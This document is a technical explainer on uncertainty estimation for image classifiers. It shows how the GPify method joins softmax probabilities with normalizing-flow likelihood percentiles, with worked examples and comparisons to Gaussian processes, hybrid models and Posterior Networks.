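# Combining softmax probabilities with normalizing-flow densities into one confidence score

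## Background: softmax confidence, unfamiliar inputs and normalizing flows

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class in its training data. People who act on its predictions usually also want a confidence score, a single number they can compare with a threshold before trusting the answer. The standard choice is the largest class probability, which compares the known classes with one another but doesn't directly measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. A normalizing flow is a different kind of network that estimates how common an input was in training. Several research groups have therefore looked for a single score that combines a classifier's output with a density or distance score. In *GPify*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026) proposed multiplying a shifted softmax probability by a rank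 taken from a flow.

Their example of the problem is a classifier trained on photographs of Japanese spitzes, which are small white dogs, and arctic foxes. Many spitzes look like arctic foxes, so for some photographs the right output is close to half and half. The classifier has two outputs, which must sum to one, and no output for "neither". If someone shows it a penguin, it may well assign 0.98 to the spitz class, and that score cannot be told apart from the 0.98 it gives an ordinary spitz.

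The photographs of spitzes and foxes are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The penguin photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different one. Most tests in this field use OOD more narrowly, to mean inputs from classes that the classifier has no label for, such as a car shown to a pet classifier. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) states this definition explicitly.

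### Softmax, and why it can rise far from the data

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn the input x into a feature vector z, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The last layer is linear. It multiplies z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of offsets b, which gives one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, v = Wz + b. The softmax function then turns the K logits into K positive numbers that sum to one:

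π(i) = exp(v(i)) / [exp(v(1)) + … + exp(v(K))]

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes spitz, arctic fox and white cat. Softmax divides their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, by the sum, 11.11, to give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, 0.67. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for detecting both wrong predictions and OOD inputs, and other scores have been compared with it ever since.

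Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same MSP of 0.67 as 2, 1 and 0, even though every class has a very low score. Softmax is also sensitive to the scale of the logits. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the MSP from 0.67 to 0.87, and multiplying the original logits by five raises it to 0.993, although the ranking of the classes is unchanged and there is no new evidence about the animal.

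The boundary between two classes is the set of feature vectors z at which their logits are equal. Because the last layer is linear, this boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the difference between the logits grows without limit in proportion to the distance from it. Suppose, for simplicity, that z is a single number, that spitzes cluster around +1 and foxes around −1, and that the spitz logit exceeds the fox logit by 2z. A typical spitz then gets a 0.88 probability of being a spitz. A penguin at z = 5, where there was no training data, gets 0.99995.

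Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, make the same point using angles. With the offset absorbed into the weights, each logit is the length of the class's weight vector times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. If z gets longer while its direction stays fixed, all the logits scale by the same factor, as in the example with the white cat.

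Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this last-layer result for whole ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of linear maps with the function max(0, t) between them. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, the logits change at a constant rate as α grows. If no two classes share the same linear part in that region, the gaps between logits widen without limit for almost any x, and the MSP tends to 1. This condition is weak, and Hein et al. find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it.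 Dividing all logits by a constant only postpones the rise in MSP.

This behaviour comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. The same authors show that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, approaches a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes as the input moves away. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, treat this near-uniform output as what any classifier should produce far from its training data.

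The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Pearce and colleagues go further and argue that the low-dimensional picture is misleading. On their account, the layers of a deep network filter for the features that separate the training classes. A penguin has few of the features that separate spitzes from foxes, so its feature vector tends to be short and to point in an unusual direction, both of which tend to lower the MSP. Softmax confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, but it offers no guarantee, because a threshold on the MSP rejects an unfamiliar input only if its feature vector lands nearer to a decision boundary than nearly all the training data do. A threshold on density rejects the input if its feature vector lands anywhere outside the training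 clusters, which is a far easier condition to meet.

### Uncertainty between classes and uncertainty from missing data

The literature has names for the two difficulties. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data themselves, from overlapping classes or noisy measurements: the spitz that could be a fox. More training photographs do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data: the penguin. A few hundred labelled penguins would remove most of it. (Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues swap the two names in their review of related work; the usage here follows their definitions.)

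In one view, aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to p(class | x), the probability of each class given the input, which softmax approximates. Epistemic uncertainty corresponds to p(x), how common the input was in training.

The second of these identifications is looser than the first, because rarity is not the same as ignorance. A spitz in a red woolly hat is a rare input, but the classifier may well handle it correctly, while a subtle change to a common-looking image can ruin a prediction. Density is a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, chosen largely because people know how to estimate it.

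### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) introduces the central idea with a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, where its density is 1. Doubling the number spreads the same total probability evenly between 0 and 2, which is twice the length, so the density falls to ½. In two dimensions, stretching one axis by a factor of 2 and the other by 3 makes each small patch six times as large, so the density falls to a sixth of its original value.

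A normalizing flow applies this calculation to a learned, nonlinear transformation. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) defines a flow as a transformation that is invertible and differentiable in both directions. Invertibility means that each data point x corresponds to exactly one point u in another space of the same dimension. The base distribution over u is simple, nearly always a standard Gaussian, so its density q(u) is easy to compute. The flow is called "normalizing" because mapping x to u turns a complicated data distribution into something close to a normal distribution.

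Write f for the map from data to base, so that u = f(x). The change-of-variables formula is

p(x) = q(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

or, in logarithms,

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes the volume of a tiny neighbourhood of x. If f shrinks that neighbourhood to a quarter of its volume, the density at x is a quarter of the density at u.

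The trouble is the determinant. For an unrestricted matrix with D rows the cost of computing it grows as the cube of D, and an ordinary neural network is usually not invertible in the first place. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, got round both problems with the affine coupling layer, which is also the building block of the flow in GPify. The layer splits its input into two parts, x1 and x2. It leaves x1 alone, and it scales and shifts x2 by amounts that depend on x1:

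y1 = x1

y2 = x2 · exp(s(x1)) + t(x1)

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. They can be arbitrarily complex because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting them. Since y1 equals x1, we can recompute s and t from the output, then subtract the shift and divide by the scale.

With one number in each part, the Jacobian is a two-by-two matrix. Its top row is (1, 0), because y1 equals x1 and does not depend on x2. Its bottom row is (c, exp(s(x1))), where c is the derivative of y2 with respect to x1. c may be complicated, since it involves the derivatives of both networks, but it drops out of the determinant, which is 1 × exp(s(x1)) − 0 × c = exp(s(x1)). With longer vectors, every entry above the diagonal is still zero, and the determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Those entries are ones for the untouched half and scale factors for the other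 half, so the determinant is the product of the scale factors, and its logarithm is the sum of the outputs of s.

A single layer leaves half the numbers unchanged, so a flow stacks several layers and alternates which half they modify. The determinant for the whole flow is the product of the layers' determinants, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

This example applies a two-layer flow in two dimensions to the data point (1, 3), using simple functions in place of the networks. The first layer keeps x1, multiplies x2 by 2^(−x1), and then subtracts x1 to give a new second coordinate, y2. The second layer keeps y2, multiplies the first coordinate by 2^(−2·y2), and then adds y2.

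- The first layer's scale factor is ½, so y2 = 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, and the point becomes (1, 0.5).
- The second layer's scale factor is also ½, so the first coordinate becomes 1 × ½ + 0.5 = 1, and u = (1, 0.5).
- The determinant of the whole flow at this point is ½ × ½ = ¼.
- The standard Gaussian density at (1, 0.5) is exp(−(1² + 0.5²)/2) / 2π, which is 0.085.
- The density of the data point is 0.085 × ¼ = 0.021, and its log-likelihood is −3.85.

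Running the layers backwards recovers the starting point (1, 3), since (1 − 0.5) / ½ = 1 and then (0.5 + 1) / ½ = 3. The forward pass maps another point, (1, 9), to about (3.51, 3.5), far out in the tail of the Gaussian, with a determinant of 1/256. Its log-likelihood is −19.66, so its density is about seven million times lower than that of (1, 3).

In a real flow, training adjusts the parameters of the networks s and t to raise the average log-likelihood of the training data. The flow could increase log q(u) by compressing all the data towards the origin, where the Gaussian is highest, but this would make the determinant tiny and its logarithm very negative. The flow that best balances the two terms expands the space where data are dense and compresses it where they are sparse.

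People often call the resulting density "exact", meaning that the trained flow computes the density under its own model of the data without approximation. That model may still differ from the true distribution, especially in regions without training data, where nothing in the training objective directly constrains the density. A density also differs from a probability in that it can exceed 1 and changes with the units of measurement, as the doubled interval showed. A log-likelihood of −3.85 means little without the log-likelihoods of other data for comparison, so GPify converts it into a rank before using it.

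### Inputs or feature vectors

In these formulas, x can be either the input itself or a feature vector computed from it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers, and a flow fitted to such vectors estimates the density of the image in all its detail. Alternatively, one can run each image through an already trained classifier and fit the flow to the resulting feature vectors, z. The mathematics is the same, but the flow now estimates the density of z. The density of the image cannot be recovered from this, because the classifier's layers are not invertible and many different images share the same feature vector.

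Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues fit their flow to feature vectors, partly because flows fitted directly to images had turned out to be poor at detecting OOD inputs. Feature vectors are also much shorter than images, so the flow can be smaller and faster to train and run. The drawback is that the flow cannot use any information that the classifier discards. If a penguin's feature vector lands in the middle of the spitz cluster, even a perfect density estimate will rate it as ordinary.

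### Declining to answer

The simplest way to act on a confidence score is to refuse a prediction, which is called selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, f and g. The function f outputs a class, and g outputs 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to answer "don't know". In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that g accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, which is the error rate if every error has the same loss. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage, and a lower curve is better.

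Classical selective classification assumes that all inputs are ID. Xia and Bouganis also allow OOD inputs and call the task selective classification with OOD data (SCOD), which earlier work called "unknown detection". In their set-up, a share α of the inputs comes from the training distribution and the rest from an OOD distribution. A correct prediction on an ID input has zero loss, a wrong one has a loss of β, and any prediction on an OOD input has a loss of 1 − β. Users can choose β but will rarely know α, which depends on where the model is used.

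The change alters what counts as a good score. An OOD detector has to separate all ID inputs from OOD inputs. In SCOD, the score has to rank correct ID predictions above both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. It doesn't have to separate a misclassified fox (ID) from a penguin (OOD), since the classifier should decline both.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that passes a threshold against the share of the other group that passes it, at every threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the AUROC more intuitively as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Researchers use the AUROC for three comparisons in work on SCOD, and eight made-up predictions can show how these differ.

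| Input | True status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct ID | 0.95 |
| B | correct ID | 0.90 |
| C | OOD | 0.85 |
| D | correct ID | 0.80 |
| E | wrong ID | 0.70 |
| F | correct ID | 0.60 |
| G | OOD | 0.50 |
| H | wrong ID | 0.40 |

**Correct ID against wrong ID.** This comparison tests something softmax should do well. The four correct and two wrong ID predictions form eight pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in seven of them (the exception is F, which scores below E), so the AUROC is 87.5%.

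Correct ID predictions score higher than OOD inputs in six of eight pairs, or 75%. In the other two pairs, D and F score lower than C, a penguin with a high score.

**All ID against OOD.** With E and H added to the ID group, the ID input scores higher in seven of twelve pairs, or 58%. This comparison is ordinary OOD detection, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues include it to check that a combined score retains the flow's ability to detect OOD inputs.

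The last figure is by far the lowest, partly because H, a wrong prediction, has a very low score. That low score is desirable for SCOD but counts as a failure in OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis centre their argument on this conflict, noting that a method can improve at OOD detection by raising the scores of misclassified ID inputs and become worse at SCOD as a result.

The same eight inputs give a risk-coverage curve if every accepted mistake and every accepted OOD input counts as one error. A threshold of 0.88 accepts A and B, giving 25% coverage and zero risk. At 0.75, coverage is 50% and risk is 25%, because one of the four accepted inputs, C, is an error. With no threshold, risk is 50%. Unlike the AUROC, these numbers depend on how many OOD inputs the test contains, so two papers that use different proportions of OOD inputs can report different curves for the same score.

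### Calibration

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that rejection only requires ranking predictions by confidence. Squaring every score in the table would preserve this ranking and leave every AUROC unchanged. A user who reads 0.80 as "right four times in five" also needs calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right.

The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

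ECE = Σ (bin size / total) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 in a bin with mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, shows both. According to *VOLTA* (2026), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized ECE and reliability diagrams. The 2017 paper also recommended correcting miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T, chosen on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers every MSP without changing the predicted classes. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and *VOLTA* lists a cumulative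 alternative that doesn't use them.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues argue that ECE is "entirely invalid" once OOD inputs are present. Any class the network assigns to an OOD input such as a penguin is wrong, so accuracy on OOD inputs is zero and any confidence above zero adds to the error. An MSP is always above zero; with 100 classes, it is at least 0.01. The objection is a sound warning, but "invalid" seems too strong. A tester can count all OOD predictions as wrong and meaningfully ask whether, over the whole mixture of inputs, predictions with a score of 0.80 are right 80% of the time. The answer depends on the share of OOD inputs, so a score calibrated for one penguin in a hundred photographs will be overconfident when half the photographs show penguins.

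## How GPify joins a softmax probability to a flow density

GPify leaves the trained classifier unchanged and uses the rank of an input's flow likelihood to lower the maximum softmax probability (MSP) towards 1/C, the chance of randomly guessing the right one of C classes.

GPify came out of robotics. *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision* (Kristoffersson Lind, 2026) describes earlier work in which a robot adjusted its camera settings, such as exposure and contrast, until the image had a high likelihood under a flow. That objective ignores ambiguity between classes, and adding softmax confidence as a second objective would have made the search much more complex. Kristoffersson Lind also wanted a number that a person supervising the robot could interpret directly. SIRC, an earlier combined score from Xia and Bouganis, has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit,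 so a single value means little to an operator.

### From a feature vector to a likelihood percentile

GPify first fits a flow to the classifier's feature vectors for a set of ID images. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues used a flow of ten coupling layers, whose scale and shift networks each have a hidden layer of 512 units. Their ID data were photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained the classifier on about 127,000 of these photographs and fitted the flow to only 4,000 others. In preliminary tests, the flow consistently worked best when fitted to images the classifier had not been trained on. They suspect that a classifier produces unrepresentative feature vectors for images it has already fitted, and leave testing this to future work. Using GPify this way therefore requires setting some ID images aside before training the classifier.

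For a new image x, GPify replaces the flow's log-likelihood with the likelihood percentile, computed against a reference set S of ID samples:

Pr(x) = (number of samples in S whose log-likelihood is no higher than that of x) / (number of samples in S)

Suppose S has five samples, with log-likelihoods of −12, −9, −7, −6 and −4. An image at −6.5 has three samples at or below it, so its percentile is 0.6. An image at −3 gets 1, and an image at −30 gets 0. The percentile depends only on the order of the likelihoods, so it has no units. In OOD detection, the percentile Pr(x) is the share of reference samples that a detector would wrongly reject if it rejected everything at or below x's likelihood.

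If new ID images come from the same distribution as S, their percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of these ordinary images score below 0.5 and one in ten scores below 0.1. A low percentile therefore means only that an input is rarer than most ID inputs. Every input less likely than every sample in S gets exactly 0, whether it is a slightly odd spitz or pure noise. With 4,000 reference samples, the smallest percentile above zero is 0.00025.

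### The Gaussian process that GPify imitates

To decide how to join the percentile to the MSP, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues studied how confidence behaves in a Gaussian process (GP) and looked for a formula with the same shape. They chose GPs because these models have a long-standing reputation for sensible uncertainty estimates.

A GP predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance, where most models predict a single number. It starts from a covariance function k, which states how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. A common choice is

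k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their observed values and ε² for the variance of the noise in those values. If the average value before any data is zero, the prediction at a new point x* is

mean = k(x*, X) · [k(X, X) + ε²I]⁻¹ · Y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) · [k(X, X) + ε²I]⁻¹ · k(X, x*)

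With a single training point at 0, an observed value of 1 and ε² = 0.1, the GP's mean at x* = 0 is 0.91 and its variance is 0.09. At x* = 1, the covariance with the training point drops to 0.61, which gives a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.67. A GP returns to its prior far from its data, so at x* = 3 the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.9999, almost exactly the prior values of 0 and 1.

These formulas predict a quantity. Predicting one of two classes takes an extra step, which *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) describes. The GP models a hidden function that can take any value, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals ½ at zero, maps that value into the range from 0 to 1. The class probability is the average of the sigmoid over the GP's distribution for the hidden value. With the cumulative normal curve as the sigmoid, a hidden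 mean of 2 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is zero, but 0.84 if the variance is 3. Far from the data the hidden mean is zero, and since the sigmoid is symmetric, the average is exactly ½. This model therefore avoids the penguin problem, provided that the penguin is far from the training data in the space where k measures distance.

The GP's variance captures aleatoric uncertainty only in part, although Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues credit it with covering both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its formula doesn't include the observed values Y, so the variance doesn't depend on whether neighbouring labels agree, and noise enters only through the constant ε. In a GP classifier, the ambiguity between a spitz and a fox shows up mainly as a hidden mean near zero. Both kinds of uncertainty then push the probability towards ½, so nobody can tell from that number alone which kind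 was responsible. GPify inherits this property.

### From two classes to the general formula

The derivation starts with one-dimensional data in two classes. With two classes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid σ(x), the probability of class 1. The percentile Pr(x) has a hump over each class's cluster of data. The GP's confidence in class 1 is above ½ over the class 1 cluster, is below ½ over the class 0 cluster, and returns to ½ where there are no data.

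The authors first multiplied the two curves. The product σ(x) · Pr(x) keeps the hump for class 1 and flattens the other one. The trouble is that it comes out near zero both for a clear member of class 0 and for an input unlike either class. They therefore subtracted ½ from the sigmoid before multiplying, so that class 0 gives negative values, and added ½ back afterwards:

GPify(x) = (σ(x) − ½) · Pr(x) + ½

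With spitz as class 1 and fox as class 0, made-up values for three photographs show what each stage does.

| Photograph | σ(x) | Pr(x) | σ · Pr | (σ − ½) · Pr | GPify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spitz | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.384 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary fox | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | −0.384 | 0.116 |
| Penguin | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |

The plain product is near zero for both the fox and the penguin, while the shifted version gives a confident "not a spitz" for the fox and ½ for the penguin.

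For C classes, a blind guess is right with probability 1/C, so 1/C takes the place of ½. The MSP takes the place of the sigmoid, which means that the score now describes the predicted class, whichever it is:

GPify(x) = (MSP(x) − 1/C) · Pr(x) + 1/C

With 100 classes and an MSP of 0.95, the first bracket is 0.94. A percentile of 0.9 gives 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.01, or about 0.86. A percentile of 0.5 gives 0.48, and a percentile of 0.02 gives 0.03. Softmax alone gives 0.95 in all three cases. A percentile of 0.5 is typical for an ID image, so an operator may see a score of 0.48 for an ordinary image even when the classifier is almost certain.

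Rearranging the formula gives Pr · MSP + (1 − Pr)/C, a weighted average of the MSP and 1/C, the probability of a blind guess, with the percentile Pr as the weight on the MSP. The score therefore always lies between 1/C and the MSP. Replacing the MSP with each class's own softmax probability gives C scores that still sum to one, which is convenient for drawing a map of confidence in one particular class.

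Adding 1/C at the end doesn't change how inputs rank, so for deciding what to reject, GPify amounts to the product of the percentile and the MSP's margin over a blind guess. Halving one factor cancels doubling the other. A photograph with an MSP of 0.60 and a percentile of 0.9 scores 0.54, ahead of one with an MSP of 0.95 and a typical percentile. A low percentile can thus outweigh a high MSP, which can be a mistake when the classifier handles a rare kind of input well. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues expect the flow to assign low density to classes with few training examples, which would lower their scores. They regard this as a likely benefit, since softmax may be badly calibrated on such classes, but they have not tested it.

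### Why not use a Gaussian process directly?

The bracketed matrix in the GP formulas has one row and one column for every training example. Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) explain in *gp2Scale* that standard training takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples and storage proportional to its square, which led to a widespread belief that GPs suit only datasets below about 10,000 points. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is small by today's standards, has 60,000 training images, so its matrix would have 3.6 billion entries and fill about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues describe the inversion as quadratic, citing *GPyTorch* (Gardner, Pleiss and colleagues, 2018), which reduced exact inference from cubic to quadratic time with a method suited to graphics processors. They still call GPs intractable for modern quantities of data.

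This is no longer true in general. Noack and colleagues ran exact GPs on more than 10 million points by using covariance functions that can return exactly zero, which leaves most of the matrix empty. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, handled more than 300 million samples with an approximate solver. Both methods are for regression, though, and a GP that compares images pixel by pixel has a second problem because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues point to this problem when they note that GPs do much worse than neural networks even on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

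Running the GP on a network's features avoids much of that difficulty, as it does for flows. *SIKA-GP* (2026) reports 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a GP on 128 features from a standard image network. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) describes a GP classifier for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that takes about 200 seconds per run. SNGP, an older method from *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), replaces the network's last layer with an approximate GP and constrains the earlier layers so that inputs far apart stay far apart in feature space. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network.

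So scale alone doesn't justify imitating a GP. A better reason to use GPify is convenience, since it works with a classifier that somebody else has already trained, whereas SNGP changes how the network is built and trained. At run time, GPify requires one pass through a small flow and a look-up in a sorted list.

### Comparing the confidence maps

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared GPify with real GPs by eye on three problems of increasing size. They chose not to run GPs in their main experiments.

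On the one-dimensional problem, the confidence curves for GPify and the GP both rise over one class, dip over the other and return to ½ elsewhere, but GPify's rise and dip are narrower. The second problem has three classes in the plane. In contour plots of the confidence in one class, softmax alone gives high confidence across a whole sector of the plane, however far from the data, while GPify and the GP give high confidence only in a region around the cluster. GPify's region is again smaller.

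The GP could not use the full MNIST training set, so the authors trained it on a random sample of 8,192 images, and it reached about 95% test accuracy. They then trained a version of UMAP that reduces the images to points on a two-dimensional map and can also turn any point on the map back into an image. This let them colour the map by each model's confidence in the digits 4 and 1. Both models show sharp boundaries where clusters crowd together. For the digit 1, the GP's high-confidence region extends into parts of the map without data, unlike GPify's, so GPify's narrower region looks like an advantage here. The authors warn against drawing firm conclusions from these plots because UMAP is an approximation. They report no numerical measure of how closely the maps agree.

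The narrowness follows from the percentile itself. If one-dimensional data follow a normal distribution, the percentile is 1 at the centre, 0.32 one standard deviation away, and 0.05 two standard deviations away. Confidence therefore loses about two thirds of its margin within one standard deviation of the centre, where most of the data lie. A GP's confidence depends on the covariance function and the amount of nearby data. GPify copies the shape of that confidence, but not the way it increases with more data. Ten thousand more photographs of spitzes would reduce a GP's variance throughout the spitz cluster, but they would not raise the typical percentile, because half of all ID inputs fall below the median however many there are.

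### Choosing the reference set

Everything the percentile means depends on S, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tried three ways of building it.

The simplest source of reference likelihoods is the flow's own training data, but the flow may overfit to it. For a feature vector of 512 numbers, the flow described above has roughly five million weights, fitted to 4,000 examples. If it assigns those examples higher likelihoods than fresh ID images, the fresh images will get percentiles that are too low. Kristoffersson Lind also mentions using the flow's validation data, which would avoid this bias but require more held-out images.

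A flow can also generate its own reference set. One draws points u from the standard Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to turn them into feature vectors, and computes their likelihoods. This provides unlimited samples, which helps when data are scarce, but they follow the flow's model of the data. Where that model is wrong, the percentiles of real ID images will not be evenly spread.

The third way is to draw u from a Gaussian with a different standard deviation. A larger standard deviation puts more low-density samples into S, so a given input ranks above more of them and its percentile rises. For a two-dimensional flow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, a point at distance r from the origin of the base space has percentile exp(−r²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation used for sampling.

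| Distance r | Percentile with s = 1 | Percentile with s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.73 |

The paper also plots the two-dimensional problem with s = 5, and the wider region looks more like the GP's. But an input at distance 4 then outranks 73% of the reference set, even though only about one ID input in 3,000 lies that far out or farther if the flow is accurate. When s differs from 1, S is not a sample of ID data, so Pr(x) is not a percentile among ID inputs.

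The main experiments use a separate s for each of four classifiers, chosen to best separate correct from wrong predictions on the flow's training set. The chosen values were 0.96 for ResNet34, 1.11 for EfficientNet-B0, 1.01 for ViT-B16 and 2.33 for Swin-B. Since three of the four are near 1, the GPify paper suggests s = 1 as a good default.

Even an s near 1 may matter, because small changes of scale add up in a long vector. Suppose again that the flow changes volume evenly, and that it maps ID data exactly to a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, the length of a ResNet34 feature vector. A typical ID input then has a percentile of about 0.5 with s = 1, about 0.09 with s = 0.96, and above 0.99 with s = 1.11. A real flow stretches space unevenly, so the actual shifts will differ. The ranking may stay much the same after such a shift, but the score that the operator reads could change a great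 deal.

### The authors' reading of the score

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues interpret the final score as the joint probability that the image is valid and the predicted class is right. In their explanation, which draws on their own field, a robot classifies an object by first capturing an image and then classifying it. Softmax gives the probability that the classification is correct, but only for an image from the training distribution. The flow gives the probability that the captured image comes from that distribution, and GPify gives the probability that both operations succeeded. The thesis qualifies this interpretation with "roughly", which is sensible because Pr(x) is a rank and the formula adds 1/C to a product.

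## Other formulas for joining classifier and density

GPify uses a rank, but other researchers have multiplied the class probability by the density itself, converted densities into counts of evidence, used densities to scale the logits, or added two scores. These formulas differ most when the softmax is very confident and the density is very low, as in the penguin example.

### Hybrid models: the joint density itself

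Multiplying the class probability p(y | x) by the input's density p(x) gives p(x, y), the joint density of input and class. *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that computes both factors in one pass. The image goes through a flow, which replaces the ordinary layers of a classifier, and a linear softmax layer predicts the class from the flow's output. Computing p(x) adds little work beyond the log-determinant. Because the flow is invertible, it discards no information, so p(x) is the density of the image itself.

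Training maximizes the sum, over all labelled images, of

log p(y | x) + λ · log p(x)

With λ = 1 this is the logarithm of the joint density. Nalisnick and colleagues got better results with much smaller weights, because an image has far more dimensions than its label and log p(x) would otherwise dominate. Their second reason for small weights is that the log-determinant favors stretching space, which makes the features more sensitive to small changes in the image, while most regularization methods are meant to make them less sensitive.

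They set λ in multiples of 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions of the image. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the test error was 0.67% with λ = 0, 0.73% with 0.01/D, 2.22% with 1/D and 4.01% with 10/D. Improving the density model thus made classification less accurate. *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021) describes a later hybrid whose softmax layer uses features from every scale of the flow. With λ = 1, that model had not fully converged after 400 passes through the data.

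The difference in dimension also makes the joint density a poor confidence score. With ten classes, the MSP lies between 0.1 and 1, so it can change the product by at most a factor of ten. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if two images differ in log-likelihood by 0.01 bits per pixel, their densities differ by a factor of 2^7.84, or about 229. Ranking images by joint density is therefore almost the same as ranking them by density alone.

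Nalisnick and colleagues reject an input when p(x) alone, rather than the product, falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at the lowest density of any training image, minus an optional margin. For rejected inputs the model outputs p(y), the share of each class in the training data, and for all others it outputs p(y | x). If the classes are equally common, the resulting confidence is GPify's weighted average of the MSP and 1/C, with the weight on the MSP jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Nearly all ID images therefore keep their full softmax confidence, whereas GPify halves the amount by which a typical image's confidence exceeds 1/C. However, a single very odd training image can set the threshold so low that the model rejects almost nothing.

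### Posterior Networks: densities as counts

Suppose someone has seen five spitzes, one fox and no cats. The raw frequencies are 0.83, 0.17 and 0, but six animals are weak evidence. A Bayesian can allow for this by adding one imaginary animal of each class before dividing, which gives 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The numbers 6, 2 and 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The three fractions are its mean, and the distribution becomes narrower as the counts grow.

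Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, estimate such counts separately for every input. An encoder network turns the input into a short vector z, and each class c has its own flow, which gives the density p(z | c) of that class's training data. With N(c) training examples in class c, the count is

β(c) = N(c) · p(z | c)

and the probability of class c is

[1 + β(c)] / [C + β(1) + … + β(C)]

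The next table keeps the ratio between the classes fixed and varies only how much density there is at z.

| Counts for spitz, fox and cat | Class probabilities |
|---|---|
| 500, 100, 0 | 0.83, 0.17, 0.002 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 |
| 0.05, 0.01, 0 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

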